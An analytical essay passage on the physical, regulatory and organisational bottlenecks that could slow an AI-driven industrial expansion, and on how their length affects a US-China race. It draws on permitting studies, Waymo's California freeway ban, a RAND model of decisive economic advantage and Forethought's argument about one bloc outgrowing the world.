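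These limits will hold back medicine more than industry. A country can build power plants and robots without new drugs, and most industrial materials need months of testing, while medicines need years. An expanding economy might also accept shorter tests, though not for structures such as dams and reactor vessels, where they would be unsafe. Binder suggests that factories growing so quickly would use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If a motor has to last only three years before a better one replaces it, the heat test that took 15 months would take a little over two.

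## Permits, regulation and the reorganization of work

A company with a tested design and the money for a factory may still have to wait for a permit. Once the factory is running, the company has to change how its people work before it gets much out of AI workers. So far, AI has mostly sped up the writing involved in permits and reorganization, even though both consist largely of reading, writing and deciding, which a huge supply of cognitive labor might seem likely to speed up first.

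### Where the time goes

Regulatory delay starts with preparing documents. For a large project that needs federal approval in the United States, the main document is usually an environmental impact statement, which describes how the project would affect its surroundings. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. AI can draft the text, but some fieldwork can only be done in certain seasons, such as surveying nesting birds in spring.

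Officials then review the application, ask questions and wait for answers. AI can look for gaps in the application before the applicant submits it, and can answer many of the officials' questions within hours. It can also help officials compare the application with earlier ones.

The law adds waiting periods. Until 2025, US federal rules gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft environmental impact statement and made agencies wait 30 days after publishing the final one. AI can sort the comments in an afternoon, but that doesn't shorten the comment period. A government can shorten it by executive action, and the Trump administration has withdrawn those rules.

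Lawsuits over federal environmental reviews can take longer than the reviews themselves. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, studied appeals court rulings on these reviews from 2013 to 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between a review's publication and the end of the case, and the agencies won about 80% of the time. AI workers could write briefs quickly and produce reviews with fewer mistakes for a court to find, but they can't increase the number of judges. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies in such cases, which may save more time than using AI to draft documents.

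Many lawsuits arise from a disagreement over who should bear a project's harms. A power line may help a distant city but spoil a farmer's view. AI can search for routes that bother fewer people, estimate losses and propose compensation. It may also be a good mediator. In an experiment that Google DeepMind published in 2024, small groups in Britain discussed political questions, and participants preferred an AI's statement of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. But the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas a farmer who fully understands the case for the power line may still refuse to sell land for it.

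### Measured savings are small or narrow

The best measurement of AI in environmental review comes from a test by OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Experts built 102 writing tasks from real impact statements, and AI coding agents drafted the sections from source documents, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). Gend's *DraftNEPABench* reports that the experts found the agents could save up to about 15% of drafting time, or one to five hours per subsection. That is a small saving for a task that is almost entirely reading and writing, though newer models may do better.

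Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reports that three agencies will spend $14 million on AI for permits. Officials will still make the decisions, but the Army Corps of Engineers expects to save 42,000 hours a year, the work of 21 full-time employees. The agency that oversees broadband projects expects to finish its shorter environmental assessments 3 to 60 days sooner. Part of the expected saving has little to do with AI. Emily Domenech, who runs the federal permitting council, said that agencies could have replaced PDF forms with online ones a decade ago.

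In nuclear licensing, a tool from Everstar produced 208 pages of a reactor application in one day, work that would have taken a team four to six weeks, according to the Department of Energy (2026). *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) points out that the pages made up a single chapter. The tool worked from safety analyses that experts had already written, and a reviewer considered the result a normal first draft. The tool had trouble distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its ordinary operating range, a distinction that matters a great deal to nuclear regulators.

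The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has to read such applications, started later, and in January 2026 it still listed its tests of leading chatbots as "pre-deployment". Dave (2026) estimates in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* that an AI-assisted process could cut review time by 65% and labor by up to 77%, but adds that adoption would take political will. Ordinary management changes have a better record so far. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits changes such as reviewing several parts of an application at once with shortening construction permit reviews by up to eight months, a modest gain for a reactor that takes ten years to build.

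The FDA, the drug regulator, has gone further in using AI. It introduced an assistant called Elsa in June 2025 and connected it to about 40 internal data systems in May 2026. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* cites the health secretary's testimony that more than 90% of reviewers now use AI. However, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes faster reviews only as a possibility. It notes that early versions of Elsa invented studies, and that reviewers could end up slower if they spend their time correcting AI.

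The FDA also dismissed about 3,500 employees in April 2025 and then rehired some of them. In November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs, and drug companies were finding it harder to deal with (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If nearly every reviewer uses AI and the agency is still short of reviewers, AI has not yet replaced much of their work.

### How China cleared its backlog

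*HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the United States is losing ground to China in clinical trials. China became faster mainly by hiring people and changing rules. In 2015 its drug regulator had a backlog of about 22,000 applications. It hired hundreds of reviewers and told companies to vouch for their trial data, after which many companies withdrew their applications. Within about two years, the backlog had fallen below 5,000. Since 2018, a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 the regulator halved that period for some innovative drugs.

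Chinese officials use AI too. In February 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's model and reported that they had cut document-checking time by 90%. Like the American results, this figure is self-reported and measures a clerical step. The drug reforms are better evidence of what shortens the whole process, and they came before AI could have helped much.

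### More filings for the same officials

AI also helps people who send documents to an agency or oppose a project. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to offer search tools to companies and the public to help them prepare permit documents faster. In 2025 a British service called Objector began selling AI-written objections to neighbors' building plans for £45. The Los Angeles Times reported that the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments that year against proposed limits on gas heaters through a company that sells AI-assisted campaigns. The agency's board rejected the limits.

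Mass comments are older than modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments submitted in 2017 on federal internet rules were fake. Officials can group identical letters and answer them once, but AI can make every letter different and raise a new technical point in each. American agencies must respond to significant comments, and opponents can sue if an agency ignores one. AI can also help officials find the points that matter, and the laboratory has built a tool for handling comments.

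Courts offer firmer evidence of growth. In a 2026 study of American federal courts, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found that people without lawyers brought about 17% of non-prisoner civil cases in 2025, up from a long-run average of about 11%. The timing suggests that AI caused the rise but doesn't prove it. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has collected more than 1,000 cases worldwide in which someone submitted material that AI had made up. Some of the additional lawsuits are surely good ones that people could not afford to bring before, but judges have to read the bad ones too. There is less evidence on lawsuits against factories and power lines.

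A small rise in filings can cause a long delay if an office is already busy. In a simple queueing model, where applications arrive at random and take varying times to decide, the average time from filing to decision is

years to a decision = 1 / (decisions possible per year − filings per year)

For an invented office, this gives:

| Situation | Decisions possible | Filings | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
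| Before AI | 100 | 90 | 5 weeks |
| Review 15% faster | 115 | 90 | 2 weeks |
| Review 15% faster, 20% more filings | 115 | 108 | 7 weeks |
| Review 15% faster, 30% more filings | 115 | 117 | Keeps growing |
| Both doubled | 200 | 180 | 3 weeks |

The outcome depends on whether filers or agencies speed up more. A company or a neighbor with an objection can start using a new model the day it comes out, while an agency has to buy it, secure it and train its staff. Filings will therefore probably increase before agencies can process them faster. An agency that falls behind can charge higher fees or, as arXiv did, ration submissions, but both measures also keep out some people with good reasons to file.

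### Waymo and the construction zones

An agency may also have doubts that faster paperwork can't settle. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has one of the best safety records of any AI system that acts in the physical world. Waymo calculates that over 271 million miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Independent researchers at an insurance industry institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

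On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describes another Waymo car that appeared to try to get around a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them.

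The DMV had good reasons. Waymo's figures for human drivers cover ordinary streets but not freeways, so the 82% doesn't show how safe its cars are at freeway speed. Crash statistics also miss a car that drives through a work zone and happens to hit no one.

Waymo had also tried before to keep its cars out of work zones. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April and a day in May when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars for a software update, but in November its cars again entered a work zone. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, which seven human drivers are unlikely to do, so one flaw may endanger many workers before anyone corrects it.

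The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. A year earlier, the department had greatly expanded the area where Waymo could operate (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). So this is only partly a case of regulation holding back a capable technology. The cars were capable on city streets, where they had permission, but not yet reliable around freeway construction. AI workers could speed up the fix by simulating thousands of work zones, but the DMV would still need a reason to trust the simulations.

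### Whether permissive places win

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it. If one American state keeps robots out, investors will build in a neighboring state that allows them, and that state will collect the profits. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China will end up with a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to stop every other country, and countries would always be tempted to break the agreement.

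Competition between states has weakened rules before. In 1980 South Dakota removed its limits on interest rates to attract banks. Citibank moved its credit card business there, and other states soon loosened their own limits.

But some restrictions have lasted for decades while neighbors were more permissive. New York banned large-scale fracking for natural gas in 2014, while Pennsylvania, which shares the same gas-bearing rock, became the country's second-largest gas producer. New York kept its ban for more than a decade and continued to burn gas from other states. European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop, a type of maize, although Europe imports modified soybeans for animal feed and farmers in North and South America have planted several modified crops widely since the 1990s. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, while neighboring France gets about two thirds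 of its electricity from nuclear power. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and did not order an end to the ban until 2025.

New York and Europe could buy gas without allowing anyone to produce it at home, which took away much of the pressure to change their rules. A state could treat robot factories the same way. Yet American gas production boomed despite New York's ban, because drillers went to other states. Binder's argument therefore holds up well for state and local rules, but it is weaker for national rules, such as those for aircraft and reactors, because a company can't escape them by crossing a state line.

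None of these technologies offered anything close to a doubling of industrial output every year or two. A country without automated factories might be unable to defend itself, whereas one without modified maize only loses some income. Governments have often set rules aside when their security was under threat. But this threat would take time to become obvious. Electricity supply takes about four years to double in Binder's build-out, so politicians would have to act on a forecast or wait several years for proof.

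A restriction in one place can also make a company more cautious elsewhere. The California order applied only within the state, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Texas and Florida could have gained from California's ban if Waymo had kept offering freeway rides there. A firm that uses the same software everywhere has reason to fix a dangerous flaw before continuing anywhere.

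### Forty years to electrify the factory

Firms that are free to use AI workers may still take a long time to use them well, as Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI's economic effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In Jotwell's example from the legal profession, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Better AI speeds up invention directly, but diffusion requires people to change their habits, training, contracts and rules. Narayanan illustrated the gap in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their essay, where he said that about 40% of American adults had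 used generative AI but that it had assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor hold to this view even for AI that improves itself, because many steps lie between a new capability and its effects on the economy. They also objected when readers took the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as support for their thesis, since the thesis doesn't depend on how good any one model is. Fast progress in AI therefore wouldn't refute the thesis, but only years of adoption data can test it.

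The classic precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Builders stacked several floors close to the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little.

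The big gains from electric power came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Electric motors supplied half of factory power by about 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast over the following decade.

David attributed much of the delay to old factories that were still too useful to scrap, and to a shortage of engineers and managers who knew how to design the new kind. AI workers could do much to relieve that shortage, since they could draw up a new layout for every factory in the country. Old factories would cause less delay in a country that was building many new ones.

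### New machines or new staff

Binder replies that AI workers will spread through the economy more like skilled laborers than like cars or trains. Firms had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an AI worker can read a firm's files, use its existing software, follow instructions in plain English and ask when something is unclear. Firms also know how to take on staff, and most new employees are useful within months. Yet the software company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to meet its target of doubling output per developer, even with nearly every advantage.

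This is a good reply for a firm that adds a few AI workers, but a weaker one for a firm that adds thousands. In 1959 the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow, because newcomers have to learn from them how the firm works. A company of 100 people can hire ten more and carry on as before, but if it hired 10,000, it would have to reorganize. AI workers relax this limit in one way, because once one copy has learned how the firm handles invoices, it can write that down for all the others. But somebody still has to decide which accounts AI workers may use, who answers for their mistakes, and which departments will shrink. People whose departments would shrink often have a say in that last decision. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* (2025) listed power dynamics within firms among the possible reasons adoption had stalled.

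The figures in Narayanan's talk came from a 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In their later surveys, the share of work hours in which American workers used generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If the share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will pass half of all work hours about five years after the August survey. If it grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it will take about 21 years. Two measurements can't show which path is right, and the difference between the paths is roughly Binder's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

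The faster path looks more likely for desk work. The surveys measure how much people use AI and miss most of what agents do on their own, which has grown greatly since 2025. The leading AI developers' revenue has also been growing about fivefold a year, so customers are paying for much more AI.

Physical industry is further behind. In the Census Bureau's 2025 surveys, only about one in ten American firms used AI to produce goods or services, and construction had one of the lowest rates. Yet construction and machinery have to expand more than almost anything else in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

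New firms could shorten the wait for reorganization. A builder that starts with AI planners, AI buyers and a small office has nothing to reorganize, and it can underbid an older rival. Many of the new industries of the early twentieth century electrified first because they, too, had nothing to reorganize. A new construction or machinery company can open fairly easily, but a new electric utility, bank or hospital needs a license first, so reorganization in those industries will often have to wait for the regulator as well.

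## What the length of the transition means for a race between countries

Equipment queues, long tests and slow permits would hold back every country in a race, but how long they last could still affect who wins. Suppose the United States will have far more AI workers than China for the next five years. If these bottlenecks lift after three years, it has two years to use its extra AI workers to build factories and power plants before China catches up in AI. If they lift after ten years, the lead will have ended five years earlier, having added little to physical production.

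### How much a head start is worth

Assume that industry in two countries barely grows until machines can do nearly all physical work, and that output then doubles every d years in both. One country reaches this point h years before the other. By the time its rival starts, the leader has grown by a factor of

2^(h/d)

From then on both grow equally fast, and the ratio between them stays the same. A leader that began with the smaller industrial base therefore has to overtake during its head start, or it never will. If the rival's base was k times as large, overtaking requires

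h > d × log₂(k)

The value of k depends on how one measures industry. Chinese manufacturing is roughly 1.7 times as large as American manufacturing by value added, and China uses about 2.5 times as much electricity as the United States. *China experiences physical AI surge* (Hernández Dalas, 2025) reports that 54% of the roughly 520,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China and 7% to the United States, a ratio of 7.7. Because this ratio counts only new robots, it shows where factories are automating fastest rather than how much they produce.

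| Doubling time (d) | Leader's gain from a 2-year head start | Head start needed in manufacturing (k = 1.7) | In electricity (k = 2.5) | In new robots (k = 7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 times | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 5.9 years |
| 5 years | 1.3 times | 3.8 years | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| 30 years | 1.05 times | 23 years | 40 years | 88 years |

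The last row is close to the recent past, since countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At that pace, a two-year head start gives a country almost no advantage. If output doubled every year, the same head start would be enough for the United States to overtake China in manufacturing and electricity, though not in robots.

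A two-year head start is probably a generous assumption. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of 10 to 20 months. A one-year doubling time is also optimistic for the early years, because the first doubling of electricity takes about four years in Binder's build-out. If the doubling time d is four years, a two-year head start gives a factor of 1.4, too little to overtake on any of the three measures. The leader might still pull ahead in particular products, since machinery output grows much faster at first.

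The head start in industry can also differ from the lead in AI:

industrial head start = lead in AI + rival's transition length − leader's transition length

If two countries need the same time to get past their bottlenecks, the one that is a year ahead in AI starts its industrial growth a year earlier, whether the transition takes three years or thirty. But the United States and China are short of different things, so their transitions may differ in length. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead in AI and needs four years to get past its bottlenecks, while China, with more robot makers and power plants, needs three. The United States still starts first, by six months. If the transitions instead take eight years and six, China starts first by six months. The same proportional advantage in industry saves more time when the transition is longer, in this example two years instead of one.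 A larger AI workforce could also shorten the leader's transition, except for steps that take a fixed time.

### A model of leads that grow or shrink

The calculation so far assumes a fixed lead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models whether an early lead in AI would grow or shrink by itself. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which the leader's gains produce further gains faster than the follower can catch up.

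The model has two blocs of countries and tracks three gaps between them. T is the gap in the quality of AI, D is the gap in how widely each bloc uses it, and H is the gap in the hardware that runs it. Each is a logarithm, so 0 means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

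change in D = ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

change in H = μY + λ₃H

Y, the gap in income per person, depends on T, D and how much capital each bloc has. If investors respond quickly, Y equals T + D, or T + H when hardware is scarce.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Whether a gap in AI quality closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | The same for the use of AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
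| λ₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wide use improves AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λ₁ of −0.14 means imitation by the follower alone would halve the quality gap in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, so the gap widens.

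When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if λ₁ is positive or if βρ is larger than λ₁λ₂. In the second case, imitation alone would close the gap, but the leader learns so much from using its AI, and then uses it so much more, that it stays ahead. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

### A shortage the leader can buy its way out of

Hardware in this model means chips, data centers and the energy to run them. If a leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, the shortage holds it back and gives the follower time. But a richer leader can also spend more on hardware, which may wear the limit away. With quick investment and scarce hardware, the condition for a growing lead becomes

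βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

or, again, a positive λ₁.

One of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios shows how much the outcome depends on reinvestment. All three λ's are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead would grow, because βρ is 0.08 and λ₁λ₂ is only 0.0225. With scarce hardware it would shrink, because βμ is 0.01 and the other side of the condition is 0.015. If μ were 0.1, βμ would be 0.02 and the other side 0.0075, so the lead would grow despite the shortage. The lead would grow in a shortage only if μ were above about 0.064. Sytsma's upper limit for μ is 0.1, which represents a wartime effort that puts about 10% of GDP into AI infrastructure, so this leader would need to invest on a scale approaching that.

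A bottleneck that money can remove tends to favor the country that is already ahead, while one that takes the same time to remove however much is spent favors the country behind. Sytsma's model doesn't distinguish the two, because it represents every physical limit by a single number. Sytsma acknowledges that this leaves out the complexity of supply chains. The United States is short of power equipment and China is short of chips, and extra income would not relieve both shortages equally fast.

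### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with most parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3 to 24 months. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years.

| Initial advantage | Lead shrinks (quick investment) | Lead shrinks (slow investment) | 100-fold gap (quick investment) | 100-fold gap (slow investment) |
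|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold by year 20. By then, these leaders were on average only about 30% richer than their rivals, which few people would call decisive. A longer initial advantage made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead shrank.

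These percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than they reflect the world. If λ₁ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, it is positive in about 62% of runs, and any positive value guarantees a growing lead. Sytsma derived the upper limit by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Changing any of these guesses would change the results a lot.

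Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, 80 got there by reinvesting in hardware, and two did so through the flywheel alone. Roughly 1,500 runs must have had a negative λ₁, and only about 5% of those reached the threshold, compared with almost 80% of the others. So the model does not give strong evidence that hardware and wide use alone would let a leader pull far ahead, though it shows that this could happen, usually late. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short article that summarizes the report, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years when AI speeds up its own development and 14.5 years when it doesn't.

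Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing and the supplies it needs to expand. In its medium version, β and μ fall by 20%, τ rises by 40%, λ₁ falls by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. Its medium version lowers β by 10%, ρ by 20% and λ₂ by 0.02. The weak and strong versions make changes half as large and one and a half times as large. They prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 in these shares of the runs that would otherwise have reached it:

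| Follower's policy | AI speeds up its own development | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

When medium denial didn't prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 0.9 years in the first group and 4.9 years in the second. The second group contains only about 80 runs, so its percentages are rough.

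Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this for leads driven by AI research, where strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it begins early and much less often if it begins later. They support it less well for the other leads, where moving from weak to strong denial triples the success rate and a follower that chooses strong denial loses little by waiting a while.

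These tests describe full-stack denial, which a follower uses against a leader. The United States currently leads in AI, so its chip controls don't quite fit. The tests are a better guide to what China might achieve by withholding magnets and batteries, or to what the United States might do if China pulled ahead in industry.

### While people still do the physical work

The main model assumes that AI can replace people completely in every kind of work. It therefore starts where the transition ends, with no shortage of electricians or machinists. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption by combining human and AI labor with an elasticity of substitution σ:

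effective labor per person = (1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

A is AI labor per person, adjusted for its productivity. A 1% rise in A raises effective labor by A^ε/(1 + A^ε) percent. This number is below 1, so every feedback loop that runs through the use of AI is weaker while human labor still matters. Sytsma expects the weakening to disappear as AI labor becomes plentiful, because the number then approaches 1.

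That is true only if σ is above 1. During the transition, AI workers do desk work and people do most of the physical work, so the two are probably complements, with σ below 1. If so, the number approaches zero. In a country with ten units of AI labor per person, another 1% of AI labor adds 0.76% to effective labor if σ is 2, but only about 0.005% if σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks. The deployment and hardware loops would then almost stop in the country with the most AI workers and would restart only when machines took over the physical work.

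A positive λ₁ is the exception, because AI research could keep improving AI even if the rest of the economy gained little from it. The sign of λ₁ therefore largely determines which country benefits from a long transition. If λ₁ is positive, a lead in AI widens by itself, and the leader ends a ten-year transition further ahead than it started. If λ₁ is negative and imitation narrows the lead by 14% a year, a quarter of the gap is left after ten years. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration, but they saw signs that it might later.

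In the model, a lead can also grow forever. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would grow very large but remain finite.

### Could one bloc outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considered a stronger possibility in August 2025. In the head-start calculation, the ratio between two countries stays fixed once both are growing fast. Davidson argues that growth itself would speed up as an economy got larger, because it could invest its output in more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. He illustrates this with the formula

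output after t years = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

where Y₀ is initial output and c is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one bloc produces 60 units and another 40, and c is 0.001. They start with growth rates of 6% and 4%. After ten years they produce 150 and 67, and after fifteen they produce 600 and 100. The larger bloc began with 1.5 times as much output and now has six times as much. Output can't become infinite, as the formula implies it would soon afterward, but the gap could become enormous before growth slowed.

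Because countries can trade with each other, the argument only works for a country or bloc that produces more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought considers it plausible that the United States could pass half, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together are already above half. However, no bloc makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for instance, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept a temporary loss of output, or separate itself gradually, if growth were fast enough to make up for the loss soon.

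He finds another objection more convincing. American AI workers would be far more valuable when combined with machines, materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services to, say, a German manufacturer. The AI would tell German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would build the next generation there. Production and know-how would spread even if the United States had a large lead in AI. A government could forbid such sales, but AI companies would lose much of their revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors.

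Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

His objection is strongest when the transition is long. While physical inputs are scarce, their owners have bargaining power, and AI companies have a strong reason to sell abroad. If robots could soon build everything at home, a leader would need foreign factories much less. Some readers in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubted that technology would spread in time. One argued that people might be unable to understand products designed by far superior AI, or that a product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson replied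 that they would have powerful AI of their own, either bought or developed. That seems likely if the rival is a year or two behind and the build-out takes a decade, but less likely if it takes months.

The head-start formula indicates how fast capital would have to grow in the fastest scenarios. Davidson imagines a single AI company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital while everyone else owns $400 trillion. To overtake them, the company would have to double its capital almost nine times, or once a month if its monopoly on advanced AI lasted nine months. He bet against this, though in the later discussion he considered it more plausible than he had at first.

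A larger economy also doesn't automatically give a country control over others. Another reader pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked this. He replied that a huge economic lead would eventually bring a technological lead large enough to disable a rival's weapons, but he called this speculative.

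### Losing the AI race and winning the industrial one

If AI workers lack physical inputs, a country with plenty of those inputs might not need the best AI. In the January 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to human-level AI.

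The essay on Astral Codex Ten describes China's plan as a "fast follow". Under this plan, China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept AI that is one or two years behind in the meantime, and put that AI to work in factories, robots, drones and weapons sooner than the United States does. A model one generation behind that runs thousands of factories may be worth more than a better one that mostly answers questions.

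China's record in automation makes the plan credible. In 2012, American factories had almost five times as many robots per worker as Chinese ones. Hernández Dalas reports that by 2024, Chinese factories had almost twice as many as American ones. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* credits automation with helping Chinese manufacturers cut costs and beat foreign competitors. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), AI-controlled machines could become a pillar of China's economic and military power if the government can carry out its plans. China also makes most of the world's humanoid robots and adds far more electricity each year than the United States. China could therefore start behind in AI but ahead in industry, and these advantages would shorten its transition.

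According to The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026), China still imports some of the best precision reducers (gears that slow a motor down and increase its force), servo motors and ball screws. A shortage of any of these could delay robot production. But Chinese firms have learned to make many other components they once imported, and AI engineers could help them learn to make the rest.

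*Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) gives a different reason for doubt, which is China's cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. Companies that can't sell what they already make have little reason to build more factories. This is a serious problem for growth that depends on consumers, but it matters less in a contest between states, because a government can order drones or power plants itself, and idle factories can fill those orders quickly.

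The main counterargument for the United States is that its lead in AI would become so large that factories would hardly matter. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that China's humanoids and drones would look less impressive if American models reached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, while Chinese models were still approaching it. This requires advances in AI to speed up further AI research, as in Sytsma's runs with a positive λ₁, before China's industrial lead becomes decisive.

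Even then, better AI would need a way around the physical limits. It might find designs that use fewer scarce parts, or get much more out of existing factories. It could also act through computers alone. One commenter on Davidson's essay expected the first group with superintelligence to look for ways to slow its rivals while it built up its industry. Sabotage would make the contest depend more on computer security and military strength than on doubling times. It would also be very risky against a country with nuclear weapons, and the attacker could not be sure of staying ahead for long enough.

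Space may be another exception. A Forethought podcast from November 2026 discusses whether the United States could make up for falling behind on Earth if SpaceX's Starship rocket gave it about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Rockets and satellites are also made in factories, so this advantage would help most if the United States could build a large industry in space before China caught up in launches.

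### When chip controls pay off

Controls on chip sales affect Chinese AI sooner than controls on chipmaking machines. Chinese companies would need 6 to 12 months to buy and install new chips, and perhaps another year to train a model on them, so chip controls tightened at the end of 2026 might affect Chinese AI from about 2028. Controls on machines limit the output of factories that China has yet to equip, so tightening them at the same time might not affect Chinese AI until about 2031.

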